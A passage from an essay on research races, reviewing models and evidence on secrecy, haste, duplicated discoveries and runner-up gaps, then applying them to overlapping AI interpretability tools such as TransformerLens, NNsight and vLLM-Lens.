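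This strengthens the case for a late entrant if there is no deadline and weakens it if there is one. Without a deadline, the expected speed-up from a fifth group that joins after a year rises from 2.55 years to 4.4 years, because the problem is now probably hard and the remaining wait long. If the result is still needed by the end of the third year, the expected speed-up falls from 0.84 months to 0.34 months, or about ten days.

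Falling confidence can also make groups give up. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two firms facing a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. Research on that stage costs money, so a firm that keeps failing loses confidence and eventually quits. Competition adds another reason to quit, because a rival may already have solved the first stage without announcing it. The firm could then expect only half of the rewards.

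In one of their examples, the first stage has an 80 per cent chance of being possible. A lone firm gives up after 0.69 units of time without success, while two competing firms both give up after 0.29. By then, the two firms have a 36 per cent chance of having solved the first stage, compared with 20 per cent for a lone firm. The lone firm keeps going, though, and its chance eventually reaches 40 per cent, so adding a second firm lowers the chance that the stage is ever solved even though it makes an early solution more likely.

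The cost of research determines which effect is larger. When Song and Zhao cut the cost to a quarter of its original level, the chance of eventual success is 76.3 per cent with two firms and 76.0 per cent with one. A second group is therefore most likely to reduce the chance of eventual success when the work is expensive and both groups would have to stop soon if they made no progress.

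## Secrecy and haste in races

The previous sections measure how much sooner the first result appears, but users may have to wait longer for a version they can rely on. A group that fears losing a race may publish before it has finished checking its work. It may also hide findings that would save other groups time. A newcomer can make both problems worse, so even if it brings the first result two months sooner, it may not bring a reliable one that much sooner.

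Charles Darwin wanted to publish a complete account of natural selection. In 1858 a manuscript from the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace showed him that he was about to lose priority, and he settled for a sketch of about a dozen pages. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2013), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, use his choice to introduce a model of when scientists publish.

### How long to let a result mature

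In the model, each of two researchers has a breakthrough at a random time, keeps it secret and decides how long to develop it. Whoever publishes first gets a reward that depends on how long they developed the idea, and the other gets nothing. Neither knows whether the other has had the breakthrough yet. If the hazard rate of a breakthrough is constant and the same for both, they wait equally long, and each publishes when

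L′(m)/L(m) = λ

Here m is the time since the breakthrough, L(m) is the discounted reward for publishing first at time m, and λ is the rival's hazard rate. The left side is the percentage gain from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the risk of losing the whole reward in the meantime. With several equal rivals, λ is the sum of their hazard rates.

Suppose each group has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Suppose also that a result developed for m years reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−m) of its full quality, which is 63 per cent after one year and 86 per cent after two.

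| Groups | Expected wait for the first breakthrough | Development time | First publication | Share of full quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 years | 3.0 years | 8.0 years | 95% |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 1.6 years | 4.1 years | 80% |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 69% |
| 5 | 1.0 year | 0.8 years | 1.8 years | 54% |

The third group brings the first publication forward by about 15 months, ten from an earlier breakthrough and five from publishing a less developed result.

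In both this paper and the version published in 2017, researchers who get better at finding ideas publish sooner and their work is less finished, because each is more at risk of the other publishing first. Researchers who get better at developing ideas gain more by waiting, so they publish later and their work is better. When one researcher has breakthroughs more often than the other, the faster one develops ideas for longer because a slow rival is less of a threat. If the faster one becomes faster still, the slower one's work gets worse. A strong newcomer could therefore lower the quality of an established group's results even when the newcomer loses the race.

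Groups in a race can wait longer than a planner would want. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, model firms that choose when to patent an invention that improves as they work on it. Fear of losing the race pushes them to patent too early, but two other forces push them to patent too late. A firm that improves its invention in secret ignores what its rivals keep spending on research in the meantime. It also ignores part of the benefit to firms that will build on the invention after the firm itself has left the field. In their multistage model, firms patent too early when there are many competitors and few firms leave, and too late in the opposite case.

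Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted this model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. The best research time for society was 43 per cent longer than the time firms took, and the inventions they patented were worth only 62 per cent of the best achievable. Nearly all of the gain from weaker patents came from having fewer competitors. Welfare rose by 46 per cent if the number of firms fell from four to two, but by 5 per cent if it stayed the same. Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe how quickly a seed's value grows with research, so they chose a growth rate that roughly reproduced the industry's research times and returns. The results show that haste could cause large losses, but they do not measure those losses directly.

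### Haste in structural biology

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked for signs of haste in the Protein Data Bank, the archive they also used to study scooped scientists. It includes scores for how well a group carried out its work, regardless of the protein's importance. Hill and Stein combined three: the level of detail in the X-ray data, the fit between the proposed structure and data the group had set aside for testing, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The archive calculates or checks the scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

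Hill and Stein expected the most haste on the most important proteins, since these attract the most competitors. To measure importance, they predicted each paper's citation ranking from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this predicted ranking the structure's potential. They couldn't use actual citations, because these also depend on how well the group did its work. They used a statistical method called LASSO to choose the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. The predictions explain about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rankings.

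They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60 per cent more likely to be part of a race. Scientists completed them two and a half months faster, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The measured time runs from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, so it excludes growing the crystal, which can be the longest step.

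#### Are important proteins just harder?

Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. This adjustment matters because important proteins might be harder to work on, which would lower quality even without haste. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same senior scientist, the gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

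A better test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have little reason to race. If difficulty explained the whole drop in quality on high-potential proteins, the consortia's structures would show just as large a drop as other scientists' do. Their quality fell by only about 0.26 standard deviations, and they spent almost two months longer on those proteins. Subtracting these differences from those of other scientists suggests that competition shortens projects by more than four months and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this quality estimate conservative, because the consortia may compete a little too.

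#### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. Those who read that it would probably appear in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for those who read that it would appear in a mid-ranking one. In a second question, scientists who were almost certain to have a rival said they would finish in 11 months, while those almost certain to have none said 17 months.

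The scientists facing a rival scored only 3.4 per cent lower on a list of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. They would cut the time by a third but drop few checks, which suggests that much of the saving would come from working harder or putting other projects aside. But people may not like to admit that they would skip checks, even in an anonymous survey. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, those in every field said they would work faster if they had a rival, and those in most fields said they would also do fewer checks.

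#### Repairing hurried work

The lost quality matters more for some uses than for others. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug requires more detail. About 35 per cent of the structures from scientists outside the consortia miss a proposed drug-design threshold for the detail of the data, and about 45 per cent miss one for how well the structure fits the data. Hill and Stein find that drug developers target structures that miss these thresholds less often.

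Later groups often determine the same structure again at higher quality. This follow-up work closes about 75 per cent of the gap between the quality of the original structures and the quality that Hill and Stein estimate the consortia would have achieved. But it is slow, with the first improvement appearing after 3.1 years on average and the best version after 4.1. It is also expensive, because a better structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment.

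Hill and Stein count between 18,963 and 54,816 repeated structures, depending on how strictly they define an improvement. At $80,000 to $160,000 each, these have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The upper figure overstates the cost of haste because it includes repeats that did not improve quality. Even the lower figure may include work that scientists would have done anyway once they had better equipment.

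### Hiding an advance

Groups also delay results by keeping useful discoveries to themselves. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms that want to develop the same product, such as a vaccine. The firms can use an existing method or first look for a faster one, as some vaccine makers did with mRNA. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or keep it secret.

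If both firms used the faster method, the vaccine would arrive sooner. But if one firm patents the method, its rival learns that it is behind. The rival may then stop looking for the faster method and use the old one straight away. This improves its chance of winning, so it will pay less for a licence.

Suppose a firm needs ten years on average to develop the vaccine with the old method. Finding the new method takes five years, and developing the vaccine with it takes another two. Firm A has just found the new method, firm B hasn't, and research costs are negligible compared with the prize.

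| What A does | A's expected share of the prize | Expected wait for the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Patents the method and licenses it to B | 83% | 12 months |
| Hides it, and may keep using it if B later patents it | 86% | 21 months |
| Hides it, but needs a licence if B later patents it | 76% | 21 months |

If A licenses its new method to B, each has an even chance of winning. Without a licence, B could use the old method and win 17 per cent of the time, so it will pay up to 33 per cent of the prize for one. At that fee, A expects 83 per cent of the prize, 50 from the race and 33 from the licence. If A hides the method, B keeps looking for it and wins only 14 per cent of the time, so A expects 86 per cent.

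A therefore prefers secrecy if the law lets it keep using a method that B later patents, a protection called the prior-use defence. Secrecy delays the vaccine by almost nine months, and B spends time looking for something A has already found. The second firm still shortens the wait. Measured from the start of the race, a lone firm would take seven years on average, two secretive firms 4.2 years and two firms that share 3.5 years. In this example, secrecy loses about a fifth of the time that a second firm could save.

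Kim and Poggi show that firms hide their advances when the prize is large and the prior-use defence is strong. Firms are more inclined to share when the prize is smaller, because finishing earlier saves both of them research costs. In their example, a firm gains by hiding its advances only if the prize is worth more than about 58 years of one firm's research costs. Increasing the prize can therefore slow innovation, although a prize that is too small attracts no research. Academic groups rarely sell licences, so they would publish a partial result only if the credit for it were valuable enough.

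### Dead ends that nobody reports

Firms hide failures for a similar reason. In the model by Akcigit and Liu, two firms start on a risky project that may be a dead end, and a safer, less valuable project is also available. A firm that discovers the dead end switches to the safer project without telling its rival, which keeps working on the risky one. The firm gains from this secrecy as long as the safer project has any value. If a firm takes two years on average to find out whether the risky project works, its rival could waste about two more years on it, or less if the first firm's success with the safer project reveals the dead end.

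Secrecy can also make a firm abandon a good project. A firm that hears nothing from its rival can't tell whether the rival is still trying or has failed and moved on. If the firm's initial confidence in the project is p and the rival's hazard rate is λ, then after t years without news its confidence is

p/(1 + (1 − p)λt)

If a firm starts with 50 per cent confidence in a project and its rival has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, its confidence falls to 33 per cent after two years of silence from the rival. If both firms reported their dead ends, its confidence would stay at 50 per cent until one of them had a result, because in this model good and bad results take equally long to arrive. The weaker firm is the one that gives up too early, because silence lowers a firm's confidence more when its rival is strong.

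Akcigit and Liu propose that an independent body collect payments from both firms in advance and pay firms for reporting dead ends. They show how to set the payments so that both want to take part and report failures immediately. The body would need to be able to check that a reported dead end is real.

Secrecy about failures may help in one way, by making groups more careful. In *Negative Results in Science*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti model two players who compete to be the first to invest in a risky project. If one player can keep bad news private, the other has to worry that its rival has held back for a good reason, and so gathers more evidence before investing.

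### When the dependable version arrives later

Suppose a field expects a breakthrough in month 24 and would then spend six months checking it, so that a dependable result appears in month 30. If a newcomer brings the breakthrough forward by a month and competition shortens the checking by a month, the first version appears in month 28, two months sooner.

If somebody can do the missing month of checking afterwards, the reliable version appears in month 29, so the newcomer still saves a month. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who published a survey of proteins from more than 700 species in 1960. If Sibley had published his results for half of the species a year earlier, others could have added the rest without repeating his work.

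If the winner took shortcuts early on, such as using a poor crystal, another group may have to start again. Suppose a group needs three months to take on the job and six to do it. The dependable version then appears in month 37, seven months later than without the newcomer.

In general, let s be the time by which the newcomer brings the first version forward, and w the time between that version and a dependable one. If the first version would have been dependable without the newcomer, the dependable version arrives later whenever w is greater than s. Users may still benefit if the rough version is good enough. Suppose it gives them a fraction x of the dependable version's monthly benefit. Over the w months between the two versions they receive x·w, whereas without the newcomer they would have had the full benefit for w − s months. They are better off only if

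x > 1 − s/w

In the example, the rough version has to be at least 78 per cent as useful as the dependable one. If haste saves four months and the improvement takes 3.1 years, as the averages in structural biology suggest, the minimum rises to 89 per cent. A rough structure might be good enough for a biologist who wants to know what a protein does, but probably not for someone designing a drug.

A newcomer can also make a dependable result available sooner. If users won't trust a result until a second group has confirmed it, a rival that has nearly finished can confirm it much sooner than a group that starts after publication. This works only if the rival continues after losing the race and does its own work carefully.

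Structural biologists once had a custom that limited haste. Groups announced when they had grown crystals of a protein, and others usually left them to work out its structure. Several groups could therefore compete to grow the crystals, which was the most uncertain stage, and the first to succeed could finish the work without rushing. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

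## How often discoveries are duplicated and how far behind the runner-up is

A winning group brings a discovery forward by however much longer the runner-up would have taken. Researchers have tried to find out how close runners-up were by counting multiples, which are discoveries that two or more groups made independently. Their estimates of the share of discoveries that are multiples range from almost all to about one in 5,000, largely because some researchers count famous inventions and others count everything that scientists publish or inventors patent.

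### Famous inventions

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, and said they could extend it, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. Merton had found 261 by 1961. He argued that every scientific discovery is potentially a multiple and that discoveries made by only one person are the unusual cases, in a passage quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014). For technology, Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant inventions, almost all of which were made by two or more teams independently and at nearly the same time. Lemley adds that many of the exceptions came from an accident or an experimental error.

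A list of duplicated discoveries can't show how common duplication is, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one group made. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, therefore started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which includes both kinds. Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for independent efforts to make each one. For 105 of them (55 per cent), somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38 per cent), somebody else had succeeded or come close.

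The lower figure is the better guide to how far behind the runner-up is. The transistor counts as a multiple discovery in the broad sense because the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926. But Lilienfeld probably never built the device, and the materials of the time were almost certainly not good enough. Without Bell Laboratories, his patent would not have led to a transistor in 1948.

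Neither share changed much over the period or differed much between types of invention. Potter found no other serious effort for 45 per cent of the inventions, so the shares, though high, don't support "almost all". Some classifications were judgement calls, because it is often unclear whether two inventors worked independently. Potter tried to exclude copies, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

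### Ordinary papers and patents

Duplicated discoveries are much rarer in samples that include ordinary work. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* compares several such samples. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Of these, 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

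In the same survey, 63 per cent of respondents said they had been scooped at least once in their career. This is compatible with a low risk on each project, because a scientist who completes 40 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of being scooped, has a 64 per cent chance of being scooped at least once.

Painter and colleagues looked at technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that reappeared in later years. Of 3,488 such terms, 197 (5.6 per cent) appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is nearer 2 or 3 per cent, because some of those papers shared an author. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used an algorithm to find 64 papers that appeared to report simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of them came from authors who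 had spread one finding over several papers. If the same proportion held in evolutionary medicine, the 5.6 per cent would fall to about 3 per cent.

The lowest estimate comes from patent law. Until 2013, an American patent was supposed to go to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could hold an "interference" proceeding to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02 per cent.

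This figure is far too low as a measure of simultaneous invention, because most applicants who filed second never asked for a proceeding. A proceeding typically cost more than $650,000 in legal fees, and Thompson and Kuhn's 2019 slides cite an estimate that two-thirds of patents are worth less than that. In the 2007 fiscal year, only seven applicants who had filed second won.

### Patent races

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found a better way to detect near-ties. The American patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm that applies during that time can't have seen the first application, as with deposits in the Protein Data Bank. The examiner, who can see both, rejects any claim in the later application that the earlier one already covers. Thompson and Kuhn count two applications as a patent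 race if they were filed within 18 months of each other and the examiner rejected part of the second for this reason.

In one such race, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent in April 2005 on a way of detecting events in the heart. Pacesetter applied for an overlapping patent eight months later. Both firms received patents, but Pacesetter had to give up some of its claims.

Thompson and Kuhn searched more than four million examiners' documents and found that 10 to 11 per cent of patents were in races. In 2005 the share was 15.7 per cent in computing, 13 per cent in communications and 4.9 per cent in biotechnology. In IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), Thompson suggests that biotechnology firms may avoid races by buying competitors or leaving a field, because a firm that loses after expensive medical trials has no patent with which to recover the cost.

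In *Comments on Ganglmar/Reimers, Kuhn/Thompson*, the economist Matt Marx (2019) questioned whether so many patents could have twins. He asked how many claims have to overlap before two applications count as the same invention, and recommended checking for false matches by hand. Thompson and Kuhn show that the paired patents are worded much more alike than other patents in the same class. This similarity makes it likely that the firms were working on closely related problems, but not that either could have supplied everything in the other's patent.

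The outcomes also suggest that the competing inventions overlapped only in part. A third of the losers abandoned their applications, compared with about 12 per cent of the winners, but the other losers still received patents, though narrower ones. Winners went on to do 14 per cent more related research than losers, whose later work moved further from the original invention.

### Why important ideas have more rivals

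The high and low counts are compatible if scientists can often tell in advance which ideas will matter, because more teams then pursue those ideas. The clearest evidence comes from structural biology, where Hill and Stein found that teams were most likely to race for the proteins that looked most promising beforehand. Clancy reports from an early version of their data that the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

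Other samples show the same pattern less directly. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been scooped, even after adjusting for how many papers they had written. In a study of 1.4 million patents, Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners more often used the valuable ones to reject a later application for lack of novelty. Valuable patents may attract more imitators, so the patent result is weaker evidence of independent invention.

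*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) uses citations to look for new papers that displace the same older one, meaning that later authors cite them instead. Such breakthroughs tend to come in groups whose sizes follow a power law, with most groups small and a few very large. If every idea had the same small chance of a second discoverer, very large groups would hardly ever occur. However, two papers can displace the same older one without making the same discovery, so the groups probably include many discoveries that are similar but not the same.

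Clancy concludes that the most important ideas usually have several potential discoverers but that most of the details don't. The risk of a long delay is greatest for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter doubts that this risk is large, because the list of historic inventions includes some that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiple discovery is still high. Testing this would require separating those inventions from the ones people were already looking for, which Potter considered doing but thought would be very difficult.

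### What the counts leave out

A firm that gives up before applying for a patent leaves no record for Thompson and Kuhn to find. If every follower quit as soon as it fell slightly behind, as in the race with ε-preemption, they would have found no races. They found many, so firms must often continue after falling behind, though perhaps only because they don't know that a rival is ahead.

Most scientists stop looking for a result once they have read it, so publication hides others who might have discovered it. The United States used to keep patent applications secret until it granted them, but in 2000 it began publishing most of them 18 months after filing. In *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) use a model to predict that this change should reduce duplicate applications. Clancy cites a study by Lück and colleagues which found that applications that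 overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent.

The drop is small, so most of the overlap must have other causes. Inventors may not search the records, or they may deliberately claim more than they expect to get. Scientists also miss published work in other fields. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) finds that six to twelve fields, including neuroscience and traffic research, independently developed equivalent mathematics for systems close to a tipping point. The number depends on how strictly one defines independence, since several of the researchers had some contact with earlier work.

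### From shares to years

Clancy turns the chance of being scooped into an estimate of how long the world would have waited. Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that somebody else publishes the idea during that year is p. If the researcher drops the project and the chance stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has published it after t years is

(1 − p)^t

If an idea has a 3 per cent chance of being found each year, the probability that nobody finds it in 20 years is 54 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, that probability falls to 12 per cent.

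| Yearly chance that somebody else finds the idea | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 85% | 120 years |
| 2% | 67% | 49 years |
| 3% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 12% | 9 years 6 months |

The middle rows cover Clancy's range for ordinary papers. The top row comes from Clancy's estimate that inventors reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions in a later decade. Clancy puts little weight on this estimate, because many people who could have reinvented an invention will have found the patent and stopped.

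The 10 per cent in the last row is Clancy's illustrative figure for an important idea, not a measurement. Potter's data allow a rough check. If rivals usually had five years to succeed independently before they heard of the invention, a 38 per cent share of multiples implies a yearly chance of success of about 9 per cent. If they had only two years, it implies a yearly chance of 21 per cent and an average wait of about four years.

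Patent races allow a similar calculation. If each race involves two patents, a share of 10.5 per cent means that about 5.5 per cent of inventions attracted a second application within 18 months. In general, if a share m of discoveries has a second discoverer within a window of w years, a constant hazard rate implies an average runner-up gap of

−w/ln(1 − m)

The estimated gap is 26 years for all patents, 17 for computing and 59 for biotechnology. The true gaps would be shorter if some races ended before the loser applied, and longer if some pairs overlap only partly. The result is still close to Clancy's for academic papers. It also fits the finding that 5 per cent of protein projects were in races that both groups finished, since about half of those projects lost.

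A second discoverer usually appears in the records only if they finished before the first result became public, so recorded gaps are short even if the true average is long. This is why there can be famous cases in which the runner-up was only months or even hours behind, despite the averages above. Among races with a gap of less than 18 months, the average gap would be 8.9 months if the true average were 33 years and 8.6 months if it were five years. Recorded gaps are therefore almost useless for estimating the typical gap. The share of discoveries with a recorded runner-up is far more informative, because it would be 4 per cent in the first case and 26 per cent in the second.

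### Does the chance stay the same?

The calculation gives every idea the same yearly chance of being found, although some attract far more people than others. Suppose that one idea in ten is obviously important and has a 21 per cent chance of being found each year, while the rest have a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 3 per cent, but the share of ideas that nobody finds in 20 years rises from 54 to 74 per cent. Somebody finds 99 per cent of the important ideas in that time, but only 18 per cent of the others. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular discovery if anything is known about how many people were looking for it.

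The yearly chance that someone discovers a particular idea can also change over time. Clancy says it may rise as a field fills in the surrounding knowledge or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. *Re-inventing Willis* lists the rediscoveries of the branching process, a mathematical model of how a family or population grows or dies out. Bienaymé and Cournot described it in the 1840s, and Galton and Watson described it again in the 1870s. The list shows no more rediscoveries until 1922, then at least five from 1922 to 1944. More scientists were working by then and more fields needed the model, so the yearly chance had probably risen.

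Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed until several botanists reported the same patterns within a few months of each other in 1900. If the chance of rediscovery had been constant over time, 34 years with none followed by several at once would be very unlikely. When a discovery has to wait for other advances, the runner-up gap depends mainly on when those advances arrive, so it would be longer the further the first discoverer was ahead of the field.

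Wars can test this without the problem of publication, because they can stop scientists from reading one another's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects grew further apart each year. If most ideas had a second discoverer close behind, the two sides should have kept producing similar work. But titles show only which subjects people chose, and the war may have changed their priorities as well as what they could read.

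The Cold War separation lasted much longer. After it ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians began to cite Soviet papers much more often. But Clancy sees no clear sign that the newly available results transformed American mathematics as a whole. The most important results may have reached Americans earlier, or Americans may have found them independently.

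### The transistor and information theory

John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who began the discussion *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, contrasts two Bell Laboratories achievements from the late 1940s. The transistor had a close runner-up. According to the Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?*, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker independently made a device early in 1948, while Bell was still keeping its December 1947 invention secret. The gap was therefore less than six months. Bell's researchers had worried that a university laboratory, such as Purdue's, might beat them.

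Shannon's information theory had no known runner-up, whereas several groups were trying to make a semiconductor amplifier. Wentworth thinks the difference lies in whether people could see the problem. The groups working on the amplifier knew it would be useful, but most engineers assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of line, so few saw a question to answer. Shannon showed that bits can measure every kind of message and that every channel has a single capacity in bits. This fits Clancy's view that the ideas most at risk of a long delay are those whose importance few people see beforehand.

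Even if information theory would have arrived much later without Shannon, its uses might not have been delayed for long. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, published the first efficient error-correcting code in 1950. It sends seven bits to protect four bits of data against any single error. An engineer without the theory could have sent the four bits twice, each time with one extra bit to check them, using ten bits in total. Computers were improving quickly, so the three additional bits might have mattered little, and other engineers might soon have found a better code by trial and error. Wentworth replies that such codes would have been useful on noisy transatlantic telegraph lines in the nineteenth century, and a clerk could have worked them out by hand, yet nobody invented them. This suggests that demand alone was not enough, but it doesn't show how long computer engineers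 would have taken after 1948.

Wentworth also argues that when two people make a discovery at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, others were probably close behind. But those two may have been the only people capable of it at the time, since otherwise one might expect ten discoverers instead of two. The same may be true of Darwin and Wallace. Nobody else published the theory of natural selection in the year or so between their joint paper in 1858 and *On the Origin of Species*, though this is weak evidence because a third naturalist with the same idea could no longer have claimed priority.

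Whether there was a third person doesn't change what either of the two contributed alone. It matters only to a funder that both groups depend on, because losing several groups at once can delay a result by much more than the sum of their separate speed-ups.

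## What one more group building alignment infrastructure changes

Alignment infrastructure is the shared software, data and services that alignment researchers use, such as libraries for looking inside AI models and frameworks for testing how they behave. A group that wants to build a new tool often finds that others are working on something similar. The race models can help the group estimate how many months its work would save, but economists designed them for patents and scientific discoveries, which differ from software.

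### Four overlapping tools

The clearest examples come from interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record these numbers, change some of them and see how the model's output changes. This is awkward to do with ordinary software for running models, so several groups have written tools for it.

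Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, originally called EasyTransformer, in 2022. In its documentation, *Transformer Lens*, Nanda writes that he found the publicly available tools extremely frustrating after he left the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. He modelled the library's main features on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool.

NNsight came next, with a code repository dating from 20 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes two obstacles the project was meant to remove: companies keep the internals of their best models secret, and the largest open models need more hardware than most researchers have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) addresses the second. Researchers write an experiment with NNsight on their own computer, and NDIF runs it on a large model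 that many users share. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to launch the service, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*.

Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, wanted a library for systems that existing libraries handled badly, such as image-captioning models and others with several inputs, outputs or separate networks. vLLM-Lens followed in 2026 as an add-on to vLLM, a program that runs language models very fast. *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* names Alan Cooney as the developer of vLLM-Lens. Its team wanted to study the largest open models, which other tools could not run or ran too slowly.

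| Tool | First public | What it added | Overlap with earlier tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 2022 | One consistent way to look inside many language models | Interface modelled on Garcon |
| NNsight | October 2023 | Support for any model written in PyTorch, a standard AI framework, and remote use through NDIF | Reads and changes activations, as TransformerLens does |
| TDHook | September 2025 | More than 25 ready-made methods and support for composite systems | Way of changing activations copied from NNsight |
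| vLLM-Lens | 2026 | High speed on models with up to a trillion parameters | NNsight already worked with vLLM |

Researchers could run many experiments with any of several tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NNsight and two other libraries, baukit and pyvene, on a model with 70 billion parameters. All three took about 2.3 seconds in one common experiment, but NNsight was about a third slower than the other two in another. The team concluded that researchers should choose a library for its features and convenience rather than its speed.

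### What the release dates can show

The roughly one year between the releases of TransformerLens and NNsight doesn't measure the runner-up gap, because NNsight's developers knew about TransformerLens and concentrated on things it couldn't do. Without TransformerLens, they might have released something simpler sooner. David Bau, who leads NDIF, released baukit in 2022, the same year as TransformerLens. So the gap may have been very short for basic experiments, even if a library as convenient as TransformerLens would have taken much longer.

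The two years between NNsight and TDHook also don't measure how long others would have needed to invent the design. Poupart adopted it when it was already public, so the gap shows only when somebody wanted a variant of it.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into parts that people can often interpret, were a closer tie. Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic published papers on using them in language models within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic's paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a toy single-layer model with 512 neurons, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. If only one of the papers had been published, the basic method would probably have reached the field only weeks later, although researchers might have trusted it less. But this is a single pair, chosen because the papers came out so close together,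 so it can't show how long the gap usually is.

A cluster of tools for very large models is more informative about crowding. On 19 December 2025, NDIF released a version of NNsight that works with vLLM on models spread over several graphics processors (GPUs). On 25 February 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, described an in-house system for a trillion-parameter model. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, 2026) presented another multi-GPU system on 7 April, and vLLM-Lens came out at about the same time. On 31 August, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announced a fifth tool, which also runs on vLLM by default. Five groups were working on similar problems within about eight months, so anyone who started a sixth project then was entering a crowded field.

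Even in this cluster, the runner-up gap depends on what counts as the result. In tests by the vLLM-Lens team, their tool was 10.6 times as fast as the current version of NNsight on one GPU. An unreleased version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. vLLM-Lens therefore probably reached its single-GPU speed only a little before NNsight did. Its lead may have been longer for models that need several machines, because its developers knew of no other tool with the same support for them.

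Like patent records, release dates leave out groups that stopped when they saw somebody else's work. They also leave out groups that never released their tools.

### How well the race models fit

#### Builders want a tool they can use

The builders' stated reasons mostly concern their own research. Nanda wanted better tools for independent work, and Lin needed a faster system for Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the insides of language models. Credit probably matters too, though people rarely give it as their reason for building something. Nanda asks users to cite TransformerLens, and academic groups publish papers about their tools.

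But these builders refer users to each other's tools rather than acting as if the first to release takes everything. The vLLM-Lens team thanks NNsight's developers for inspiration and recommends NNsight or TransformerLens for work that vLLM-Lens doesn't suit. TransformerLens briefly had its own component for sparse autoencoders. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer announced its removal and directed users to another library, SAELens.

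A later tool can still attract users if it is better, so builders have less reason to hurry or hide their plans than firms in a patent race. Those who are building a tool only to use it also have more reason to stop, because they gain little from finishing once another group has supplied one. A newcomer who announces a project early may therefore lead several such builders to stop, which reduces the speed-up but lets them return to their research.

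#### A private tool reaches only some users

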